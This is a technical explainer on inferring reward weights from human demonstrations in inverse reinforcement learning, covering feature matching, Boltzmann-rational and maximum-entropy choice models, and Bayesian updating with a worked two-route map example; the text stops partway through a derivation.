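# Inferring reward weights from human demonstrations: Boltzmann-rational choice, Bayesian updating and transfer to new tasks

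## Learning what a person wants from what the person does

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, the learner is given the behaviour and has to infer the reward function. The agent is usually a person, such as a driver or a helicopter pilot, and the learner is a program that has to predict what the person will do or do the task itself.

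Researchers study this problem largely because reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver weighs following distance against speed, keeps away from the kerb and pedestrians, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and dislikes changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could put numbers on these trade-offs. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. In this literature, a demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions a person took in them.

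*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner holds a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it with each observed action. The paper also separated two uses of the inferred reward. Sometimes the reward is of interest in itself, as in a model of how an animal learns or how an opponent plays poker. In apprenticeship learning, the learner uses the reward to produce a policy of its own. Both uses rest on a belief that Abbeel and Ng attribute to the whole field, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". How far rewards transfer depends on conditions that require some definitions.

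### A map with two routes

A walker stands at a fork and wants to get home. One path takes 4 steps, and 2 of its cells are mud. The other takes 6 steps, all dry. Each step lowers the walker's reward by 1, and each mud cell lowers it by a further w, a number only the walker knows. Both paths are one-way, so the walker chooses only once.

| Route | Steps | Mud cells | Total reward | If w = 0.5 | If w = 3 |
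|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy | 4 | 2 | −4 − 2w | −5 | −10 |
| Dry | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Such a problem is usually described as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations the walker can be in (here, the cells), and its actions are the moves available in each state. The dynamics give the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. On this map every move succeeds, but on icy ground a step might land the walker in a cell next to the intended one 10% of the time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. The final component is the reward function.

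A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a given starting point. The Q-value of an action, written Q*(s,a), is the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Programs compute these quantities with the Bellman equations, which split a total into the reward for the present step plus γ times the value of the next state. The walk ends, so γ can be set to 1. At the fork, the muddy path then has a Q-value of −4 − 2w, which is −1 for the first step plus −3 − 2w for the rest. The dry path has a Q-value of −6, which is −1 plus −5. A walker who chooses perfectly therefore takes the muddy path when w is below 1 and the dry path when w is above 1.

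The threshold depends on the discount factor γ. If γ = 0.9 and the mud lies in the second and third cells of the muddy path, the two routes tie at w ≈ 0.73, because the extra steps of the dry route come last and are discounted most. A learner that assumes the wrong γ will therefore infer the wrong w from the same walk. The examples below keep γ = 1.

### The problem run backwards

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. As Ramachandran and Amir restate it, the learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in various circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function the agent is optimising. In the map example, the learner sees which way the walker turns at the fork and must infer something about the reward weights w.

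Control engineers had met the same question more than three decades earlier. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman looked for all the costs that a given control law (a policy for steering a machine) minimises, considering only linear systems and quadratic costs. Even in this restricted case, Kalman found that some laws that keep a system stable are not optimal for any meaningful cost, and characterised the laws that are, as *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) recounts.

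Within a year, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) had applied the method to people. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, they took mathematical models of human operators from the literature, assumed that the operators were optimising something, and computed the cost function weights that would make them optimal. The data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea of an optimising operator. They worked backwards for much the same reason as Abbeel and Ng. Designers of the time chose a performance index by "cut-and-try", changing it until the result looked good. Obermayer and Muckler also pointed out that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some cost function, so the problem is trivial unless the choice of cost functions is restricted.

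Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the Markov decision process version its first full treatment. They began with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the person's whole policy, and characterised every reward function for which that policy is optimal. The condition is that in no state does another action have a higher Q-value than the person's action. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives it from the Bellman equations. If rewards depend only on the state, the reward of the present state is the same whatever the person does next, so it cancels, and only the values of the possible next states remain to compare. In matrix form,

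(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the person's policy, and P_a holds those under action a. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the person keeps following that policy. Because the unknown R enters linearly, a standard linear program can search the set. Ng and Russell also considered large state spaces, where the reward is a combination of features, and the more realistic case in which the learner has only a finite number of recorded trajectories.

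A learner could also skip inferring a reward and use behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the demonstrator's action in each state. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) cite ALVINN, a driving system from the late 1980s, as an early success. Its neural network mapped a camera image of 30 by 32 units to a steering decision through a single hidden layer of five units, and it drove a vehicle across North America. Osa and colleagues recommend choosing whichever approach describes the behaviour most compactly. Steering within a lane is close to a reflex, so a direct mapping from image to action describes it well. Behaviour that involves planning far ahead may have a complicated policy but a simple purpose, which a reward can describe more compactly. On the two-route map, a clone of the walker would learn to go around at this fork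 but would learn nothing about mud, which is enough as long as the map stays the same.

### Linear rewards and feature expectations

Most of the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The features φ are measurable properties of a situation, the reward weights w are numbers that say how much each property counts, and reward = w·φ, meaning that one multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. On the map there are two features, one that equals 1 for every step and one that equals 1 for every mud cell. The weights are −1 and −w. (In general statements w stands for the whole list of weights. On the map it remains the price of one mud cell.)

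Linearity simplifies the value of a policy a great deal. Writing E for the expected value when a person follows policy π, and s_t for the state at time t,

value of π = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

The weights are constants, so they factor out of the expectation and leave μ(π), the policy's feature expectations. These are the expected discounted sums of each feature when someone follows π. The list μ(π) has one entry per feature, however many states the world has, and two policies with the same μ have the same expected total reward under every w. On the map, μ(muddy) = (4, 2) and μ(dry) = (6, 0). A walker who tosses a fair coin at the fork has μ = (5, 1), the average of the two.

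Now suppose that the person follows policy π_E and chooses perfectly. Then no other policy does better under the person's true weights, so for every alternative π

w·(μ(π_E) − μ(π)) ≥ 0.

For one alternative policy π, the weights that satisfy this inequality fill a half-space whose flat boundary passes through zero and is perpendicular to μ(π_E) − μ(π). Each policy the person could have followed but didn't gives one such half-space, and the true weights lie in the intersection of them all. Let a be the weight of a step and b the weight of a mud cell. If a walker takes the dry route, then 6a ≥ 4a + 2b, which reduces to a ≥ b. If a is already known to be −1 and we write b as −w, this becomes w ≥ 1. The learner needs only μ(π_E) from the person, which it can estimate by averaging the feature totals over the demonstrations.

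### Where a perfect demonstrator leads

The inequalities always allow the useless solution w = 0, because every boundary passes through zero. With these weights, every route is optimal, including the one the learner saw. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count such degenerate rewards as part of the field's central difficulty, which is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Requiring the observed route to be strictly better than the others rules out zero but still allows weights close to zero, since (−0.001, −0.003) ranks the two routes exactly as (−1, −3) does.

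Ng and Russell's linear program uses a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit: it picks the one that separates the observed policy most widely from the alternatives. This produces a single answer, but the answer depends a good deal on the heuristic. On the map, with a penalty of 1 per step, the dry route beats the muddy one by 2w − 2. This gap grows without limit as w increases, so the program returns the largest w that the designer allows. Yet a single dry walk is evidence only that w is at least 1, and gives no reason to prefer 50 to 1.5. Adding a penalty on large rewards can lower the result, but then the designer's choice of penalty determines the answer.

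Mistakes do more damage. Suppose a walker's true w is 3, and the walker goes around the mud nine times but once, distracted by conversation, walks straight through it. The nine dry walks give a ≥ b. The muddy walk, read as another perfect choice, gives b ≥ a. Only a = b satisfies both. After one slip in ten walks, the learner has ruled out the true weights and become certain that w = 1, so that a mud cell carries exactly the same penalty as a step. If the map also has a pointless dry loop of 8 steps, and the walker strays onto it once, the only weights left are a = b = 0. If the learner is also required to give steps a positive penalty, no weights fit at all. Ge, in the slides *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists this among the basic problems of the approach, noting that the constraints become infeasible if the expert is not optimal.

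The Bayesian method assumes that the person tends to choose better actions, with some noise, so the tenth walk cannot by itself overturn the evidence from the other nine. It could if each walk ruled out all reward weights under which it was not optimal.

### Matching features instead of recovering weights

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get useful behaviour out of demonstrations without settling which weights are the true ones. If the learner can find a policy whose feature expectations are close to the person's, that policy must earn nearly what the person earns, whatever the person's weights happen to be. The argument takes one line. For weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

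|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε

whenever the two lists of feature expectations lie within a distance ε of each other. Their algorithm looks for such a policy by alternating between guesses at the reward and best responses to the guess. It needs the features, the dynamics, and a subroutine that finds the optimal policy for any given reward.

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
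2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the person outperforms every policy collected so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses to find the widest gap between two groups of points. When the algorithm stops, the designer can inspect the collected policies and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can draw one of them at random at the start of each run and follow it throughout, with the odds chosen to bring the average feature expectations as close to the person's as possible. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, by Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, describes the task geometrically, as projecting the expert's feature expectations onto the polytope of all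 feature expectations that some policy can achieve. On the two-route map, the polytope is the line segment from (4, 2) to (6, 0).

On this map, the algorithm finishes in one round. Say the walker went around the mud in three walks out of four, so that μ(π_E) = (5.5, 0.5), and the algorithm starts from the muddy route. The weights that most favour the walker over this route point in the direction (1, −1). The dry route is optimal under these weights, so the algorithm adds it to the collection, and a mixture of three parts dry to one part muddy matches μ(π_E) exactly. However, the guessed weights put a positive value on every step, while the real walker loses 1 point of reward per step. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward and that the guarantee covers only performance. The learner also copies mistakes, so if the one muddy walk was a slip, it will take the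 muddy route a quarter of the time anyway.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features k. They also bounded the number of demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy comes within ε of the person's performance if the learner sees at least

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

of them. Neither the number of states nor the complexity of the person's policy appears in this expression. It is a worst-case figure and a generous one: for two features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total and 95 per cent confidence, it comes to about 1,750 demonstrations.

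Far fewer trajectories sufficed in the experiments. One experiment used grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions of which a few carried reward, with moves that failed 30 per cent of the time. The algorithm came close to the expert after a handful of trajectories, while three methods that copied actions needed many more. Two of the three, which used a single rule for choosing actions in each region, never came close to the expert. The comparison somewhat favours reward learning, because the algorithm was given the exact dynamics and its features were the same regions that determined the reward.

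The other experiment used a driving simulator. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous, and the learner imitated every style recognisably. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to measure against, so they judged success by eye and by comparing feature expectations, and chose the final policies by inspection. The learned weights mostly made sense, although the theory does not guarantee this. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful driver, +0.234 for the driver who tried to hit other cars, and 0.009 for the driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored the traffic.

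### What the features leave out

All of this takes the list of features as given, and the learner cannot learn about a consideration missing from that list. Suppose the walker hardly minds mud but is afraid of a dog that lives beside the muddy path. A learner whose only features are steps and mud sees the walker go around and concludes that w is at least 1. More walks on the same map strengthen this mistaken conclusion. The learner attributes the detour to the mud because the mud and the dog always occur together on this map, so it will expect the walker to avoid mud where there is no dog. Osa and colleagues describe a similar failure that occurs when the robot's sensors miss something. A person moves around an obstacle that the robot cannot detect, and the robot learns to make the detour even when nothing is in the way.

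Abbeel and Ng showed that if the features describe the true reward up to some error in each state, the learned policy falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest such error. Leaving out a slight preference for shade therefore does limited harm. But if the features leave out the dog, and the dog is the whole reason for the walker's choice, the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

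The reward must be linear in the weights, but the features can be anything the learner can compute. If mud matters only to a walker in good shoes, then "mud cell, in good shoes" can be a feature. With a separate feature for every pair of state and action, a linear reward can express any reward function. But Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations rises with the number of features, and in their grid experiment the learner needed fewer trajectories when it knew in advance which regions carried reward. A weight attached to one particular cell also gives no information about a cell on another map. Abbeel and Ng left the automatic construction of features as an open problem. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) were among the first to take it up, in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and they tested their learned driving policies on a stretch of highway that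 the training had not included.

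## How the Boltzmann-rational model describes a person's choices

A walker with w = 3 who goes around the mud nine times and walks through it once breaks the inequalities of the previous section, because they allow no mistakes. The Boltzmann-rational model makes a weaker assumption: the person takes better actions more often, but not always. In state s, a person with reward weights w takes action a with probability

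P(a | s, w) = exp(β·Q*(s,a;w)) / Σ exp(β·Q*(s,a′;w)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. The exponential turns each Q-value into a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Programmers call this operation a softmax. The rationality coefficient β sets how sharply the person's choices favour better actions.

At the fork, the muddy path has a Q-value of −4 − 2w and the dry path one of −6, so the formula reduces to

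P(dry) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2w − 2))).

| β | w = 0.5 | w = 1.5 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the walker picks a path at random, however heavily mud is penalised. To see what happens when β is large, we can divide the top and bottom of the formula by the exponential of the best Q-value. The best action then contributes 1 to the sum, and an action that is worse by some gap contributes exp(−β·gap), which shrinks towards zero as β grows. The model therefore approaches the perfect chooser, except that actions tied for best are equally likely. With w = 3 and β = ln(9)/4, or about 0.55, the walker takes the dry path with probability 0.9, which matches nine dry walks out of ten. A muddy walk then has probability 0.1, so it no longer rules out the true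 weights.

Under the model, people make a mistake less often when it loses them more reward. At β = 1, a walker with w = 1.5 takes the wrong path 27 per cent of the time, losing 1 point of reward. A walker with w = 3 would lose 4 points and takes the wrong path 2 per cent of the time. If people instead erred at a fixed rate, both mistakes would be equally common. Because the error rate depends on the loss, a learner can infer the size of a weight, and not just its sign, from how consistently a person chooses. But choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. On the map, the fixed penalty of 1 per step sets the scale.

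Notation for the coefficient varies between papers. Ramachandran and Amir write it as α and describe it as the learner's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it c. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide the Q-values by β instead of multiplying by it, so a β of 10 means nearly random choice in their paper, whereas in most papers it means a strong preference for the actions with the highest Q-values.

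Ramachandran and Amir also make two assumptions about the person. The first is that the person is trying to collect as much reward as possible, which excludes a walker who takes the muddy path just to find out what it is like. The second is that the person's policy stays the same over time, so getting wet feet yesterday doesn't affect the walker's choice today. They chose the exponential form mostly for convenience, because it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with".

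### Where the exponential comes from

Psychologists, economists and statisticians have arrived at the same formula from different starting points. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the psychological route from Luce's choice axiom, which implies that each option o has a desirability v(o) and that a person picks it with probability v(o)/Σv. The odds of picking a over b are then v(a)/v(b), whatever other options are available. If a third path opens at the fork, the walker may take the muddy and dry paths less often, but the ratio of how often they take each stays the same.

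Luce's axiom leaves the form of v open. Suppose we also require that adding the same reward to every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Then v(r + c)/v(r) must be the same for every r, and among continuous functions only exponentials have this property. Setting v = exp(βr) gives what Bobu and colleagues call the Luce–Shepard rule. This requirement is strong, because it implies that a walker choosing between 4 and 6 steps is exactly as sensitive to the difference as one choosing between 104 and 106.

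Economists usually start from a person who always takes what seems best but misjudges the options a little. Let the apparent value of action a be βQ_a + ε_a, where each ε_a is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Write S for the sum of exp(βQ_b) over all the actions. Action a wins if its apparent value is some x and every other value falls below x. Adding up over all x gives

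P(a) = ∫ exp(βQ_a)·e^(−x)·exp(−S·e^(−x)) dx = exp(βQ_a)/S,

which is the Boltzmann-rational formula again. Measured in reward, the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. For the walker with β ≈ 0.55, that is a typical misjudgement of 2.3 points per route. The derivation needs the errors to be independent across options, which is hard to believe when two options are nearly the same.

The statistical argument requires no assumptions about how the person thinks. If we know only the person's average reward and want to assume nothing more, a standard rule is to choose the distribution over actions with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy measures spread, and it is zero when the choice is certain and log n when n options are equally likely. Maximising entropy while holding the average reward Σ p·Q fixed gives −log p(a) − 1 + βQ(a) + λ = 0 for every action a, where λ makes the probabilities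 sum to 1 and β enforces the average. Solving this equation shows that p(a) is proportional to exp(βQ(a)).

With two routes, the average already determines the probabilities, so the maximum entropy rule adds nothing. The rule is needed once the 8-step dry loop is included as a third route. For a walker with w = 3, the short dry route is worth −6, the loop −8 and the mud −10, and an average of −6.4 could come from never taking the loop or from never taking the mud. The maximum entropy rule gives probabilities of about 0.826 for the short dry route, 0.147 for the loop and 0.026 for the mud, with β ≈ 0.86. Here β is the number that reproduces the observed average.

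With two options a and b, the formula becomes P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q_a − Q_b))). Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which each competitor has a strength, here exp(βQ), and its probability of winning is its share of the two strengths' total. The same formula describes a walker choosing at a fork and a person judging which of two recorded walks is better, so a learner can combine both kinds of evidence about the same weights.

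### Three models that share a name

Authors use "Boltzmann", "softmax" and "maximum entropy" loosely for at least three models. These models agree when the person makes a single decision and nothing follows from it, but they differ when one choice leads to another.

For example, a person with β = 1 and no discounting might choose between going left and going right. Going left ends the task with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second state with five actions, each ending the task with a reward of 0.9.

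Ramachandran and Amir's model applies the softmax to Q*, which assumes perfect behaviour from the next step on. In effect, the model describes someone who may make a mistake now but plans as if they will make none later. Going right is therefore worth 0.9, the value of the best action available there, and the person goes left with probability e^1/(e^1 + e^0.9) = 0.525. The number of actions on the right doesn't affect this probability.

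In the trajectory-level model, the person chooses a whole path at once. Many mixtures of policies can match a person's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng had left open which to prefer. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those that match. When every move succeeds, this distribution gives each path a probability proportional to exp(w·f), where f lists the path's feature totals. There is no separate β, because scaling the weights has the same effect. In the example there are six paths, one worth 1 and five worth 0.9, so the person goes left with probability e^1/(e^1 + 5e^0.9) = 0.181.

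The maximum causal entropy model, from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, returns to choosing one action at a time but changes the values. The person maximises expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of each choice made along the way. The resulting policy is a softmax over a different quantity, which satisfies

Q_soft(s,a) = reward + γ·E[V_soft(s′)],
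V_soft(s) = (1/β)·log Σ exp(β·Q_soft(s,a)).

Replacing the second line with an ordinary maximum gives back the Bellman equations for Q*. In the example, the state on the right has a soft value of 0.9 + log 5 ≈ 2.51, because the person can choose among five nearly equal actions there. Going left therefore has probability e^1/(e^1 + e^2.51) = 0.181, as in the trajectory-level model. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the two models are identical whenever the starting state and the result of every action are certain.

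As β rises, the gap between the two answers first widens, from 0.34 at β = 1 to about 0.38 near β = 8, and then shrinks. Under maximum causal entropy, the person prefers left only when β exceeds 10·log 5, or about 16. A learner that wrongly assumes a softmax over Q* and observes people going right 82 per cent of the time will infer that going right is worth about 2.5, although each action there has a reward of 0.9.

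Ziebart and colleagues argued in 2008 that the softmax over Q* gets such cases wrong. In their example, three equally good paths lead from A to B. One leaves A by a separate road, and the other two share a road before splitting. The softmax over Q* gives the separate path a probability of 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each, while the trajectory-level model gives each path a third. The softmax probabilities change for the return trip from B to A, though the paths are the same. The softmax can also give the path with the highest reward a lower probability than another path.

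The entropy term also has a psychological justification. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. A traveller who might miss a connection may sensibly take the direct train, and the entropy term roughly captures this by favouring plans that are less sensitive to mistakes. The match is only rough because the soft value of a state is never lower than the value of its best action. The term therefore adds a bonus where many actions are nearly as good as the best, but subtracts nothing where a single mistake would be disastrous.

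From here on, "Boltzmann-rational" means the softmax over Q*. Bobu and colleagues, like many roboticists, use the name for the formula over whole trajectories.

### When the outcome depends on luck

The trajectory-level model is inaccurate when actions have random results. Its 2008 version multiplies the exponentiated reward of a path by the probabilities of the random transitions along it. Ziebart and colleagues presented this as an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

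*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has an example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, in which the assumption fails. A person can reach a goal by a long, safe path or by a shortcut that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. The goal is worth 1 and the disaster −100. On average the shortcut is worth −49.5, so with β = 1 a softmax over Q* gives it a probability of about 10⁻²². The trajectory-level model compares three paths instead:

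- the safe path, with weight e^1 ≈ 2.72
- the shortcut that succeeds, with weight ½·e^1 ≈ 1.36
- the shortcut that fails, with weight ½·e^(−100), which is practically zero

The person in this model takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost never comes to harm. If each step also reduces the reward by 1 and the safe path is one step longer, the person takes the shortcut 58 per cent of the time. No real policy could produce these figures, because half of all attempts at the shortcut end badly whatever the person wants. The model treats the person as able to choose a good outcome in exchange for a penalty of log 2, or 0.69 points of reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) similarly says that the agent assumes it can influence the dynamics to a limited extent.

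The trajectory-level model goes wrong because it values a gamble at log E[exp(V)], which the best outcome dominates, whereas the causal model uses the plain average, E[V]. For the shortcut, these values are 0.31 and −49.5. The error affects learning as well as prediction. Changing the disaster's value from −100 to −5 hardly alters the probability of the shortcut in the trajectory-level model, so a learner using that model can infer almost nothing about how much a person fears the disaster from seeing them avoid it.

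| Model | Probability of left, first example | Probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over Q* | 0.525 | about 10⁻²² |
| Trajectory-level maximum entropy | 0.181 | 0.333 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.181 | about 10⁻²² |

The word "causal" in the 2010 model refers to this repair. Each action may depend on the states so far but not on states still to come, because a person at the start of the shortcut cannot yet know how it ends. Osa and colleagues point out that causal entropy also has the benefit of counting only the randomness in the person's own choices. Entropy measured over whole paths includes randomness from the environment as well, so maximizing it favors policies that head for unpredictable places. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to very large populations of interacting agents.

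Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that their distribution minimises the worst-case log loss for predicting a person's actions one at a time, over every behaviour with the observed feature expectations. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy demonstrations of hovering, each 100 time steps long. The best controller for the learned costs did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs. A method that looked for costs under which the demonstrations were optimal did poorly, because no such costs existed. A program generated the noise, so the test provides little evidence about how people err.

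### Three copies of the same route

A well-known weakness of Luce's axiom is that adding near-copies of one option lowers the probability of the others too much. Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right and likes both equally, so that each has a probability of 1/2. If the right-hand route is split into three copies that differ by a few centimetres, the axiom requires the odds between the left route and each copy to stay even, so all four routes get 1/4. The probability of going left has halved, although the person has gained no meaningfully different option. In terms of Gumbel noise, the right-hand side now gets three independent random draws instead of one.

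This problem arises constantly in robotics because the paths an arm can take through a room form a continuum. Some regions contain many similar paths, while others, such as a narrow gap between two obstacles, contain few. Bobu and colleagues worked out how this affects a learner that uses the trajectory formula. If the person demonstrates a path from a region with many similar paths, the good alternatives nearby make the choice look improbable under any reward, and the robot learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from a path in a region with few alternatives.

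The softmax over Q* avoids this problem only if the copies share their first step. The left route gets probability 1/4 if the three right-hand paths separate at the start, but 1/2 if they separate one step later, so a designer can change the predictions just by drawing the map differently. The dispute with Ziebart and colleagues is over whether paths of equal reward should be equally probable. That seems right for three separate roads across a city but wrong for three ways of going around the same chair.

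Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction, LESS, that divides the exponentiated reward of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ̄) dξ̄.

Here ξ is a path, and s(ξ, ξ̄) is a similarity score that is highest when two paths have the same features and decreases as their features differ more. In the example, each copy on the right has three times the density of the left route, so its weight falls to a third and the left route's probability returns to 1/2. The idea is adapted from an economic model in which a person first picks an attribute, such as the colour green, and then picks among the options that have it.

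They tested the correction on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with one good path on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5 per cent chose the left one. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, equal in length and number of turns. The trajectory formula predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, while LESS predicted no change. The observed share was 41 per cent, which differs significantly from the first prediction but not from the second. With 37 people choosing once each on a single grid, this is good evidence that people do not treat copies as fully separate options, but weaker evidence that copies have no effect at all. Both models also predicted an even spread over the three right-hand paths, but people somewhat preferred the one that kept furthest to the right.

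A better model of choice did not always improve learning. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, the learner inferred the reward more accurately when it assumed the model that had generated them. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Because the robot cannot consider every path, it compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths, and its conclusions should not depend much on the sample. In a task where the mug had to stay clear of a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the uncorrected formula from single demonstrations when the sample held 100 paths or fewer, but the advantage had disappeared by 300. When all 12 people's demonstrations were pooled, the uncorrected formula was more consistent. LESS measures similarity by the features the designer has supplied, so a missing feature can distort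 the correction as well as the reward.

### Predicting people

Brown and Niekum call the softmax an effective model of human behaviour, citing studies that used it to learn from human demonstrations and others that used it to predict what people would do. The best-known work they cite, *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009), is about how people interpret the actions of others. Participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes towards possible goals. In one experiment they judged the figure's goal while it was still moving, in another they judged it afterwards, and in a third they predicted what the figure would do next.

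The researchers compared these answers with those of a Bayesian program that assumed the figure was Boltzmann-rational. The figure could stay put or move in eight directions. Until it reached its goal, it received a penalty of 1 for each straight move or pause and √2 for each diagonal move. Different versions of the program allowed for goals that change along the way or for stops before the final goal, and one relied on little more than the direction of movement. Baker and colleagues concluded that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least in displays this simple, and that they are flexible about the kinds of goal they attribute. They also cite experiments in which infants of 6 to 12 months watched moving shapes and expected a shape to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal, even after the surroundings had changed.

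These findings support the model as a description of how observers interpret actions. The moving figures were animations made for the experiment, so they cannot show that people's own mistakes follow an exponential rule. The distinction matters for a robot that has to understand people, because a person can read others well using a model that fits nobody's behaviour exactly. Skalse and Abate note that human demonstrations differ measurably from data generated with the standard models, and some of the differences are systematic biases.

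The 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues provides evidence about people's actions from a much larger data set. They recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 states. The reward had 22 features, such as miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

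| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Softmax over Q*, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over Q*, best route under the learned weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Trajectory-level maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The softmax over Q* predicts drivers' routes clearly better than assuming they take the fastest route, and the trajectory-level model does slightly better still. But most of the gain seems to come from the learned weights. With those weights, assuming that drivers make no mistakes predicted their routes marginally better than the softmax model's most probable route did.

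Only the log probabilities measure how well each model describes the spread of drivers' choices. By this measure, the trajectory-level model gave the driver's actual route almost three times as much probability on a typical trip. Part of that difference may arise because Ziebart and colleagues restricted their own model to a class of reasonably good routes, and excluding bad routes raises the probability of all the others.

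## How each observed action updates the belief over reward weights

The Boltzmann-rational model goes from reward weights to choices. A learner has the choices and wants the weights, so it applies Bayes' theorem. It starts with a prior P(w), its probability distribution over the weights before it sees any demonstration. The posterior is the distribution after it has seen the demonstrations D:

P(w | D) = P(w) · Π P(a_t | s_t, w) / P(D).

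The product runs over every recorded pair of state and action, and each factor is the softmax probability of the action the person took. Dividing by P(D), the sum of the numerator over all possible weights, makes the posterior add up to 1. If only one action was available at a step, its factor is 1, so on the two-route map only the choice at the fork affects the posterior.

Each factor has its own denominator, Σ exp(β·Q*(s_t,a′;w)), which changes with w. Ramachandran and Amir combine the denominators into a single constant and ignore it when they analyse their algorithm. If the learner ignored the denominators in the map example, a dry walk would carry no information, because the dry route has a Q-value of −6 whatever w is. A muddy walk would contribute exp(−4 − 2w), which always favours small w, so the learner could only ever lower its estimate of how much the walker minds mud. *Preference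 elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* criticises Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 formula as ad hoc and "probably the weakest point in this approach". In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim avoid the problem by writing out a separate denominator for each state.

### Why the dynamics cancel

The full probability of a demonstration also includes the world's part in it. Writing T for the dynamics, it is

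P(s_1) · Π P(a_t | s_t, w) · T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

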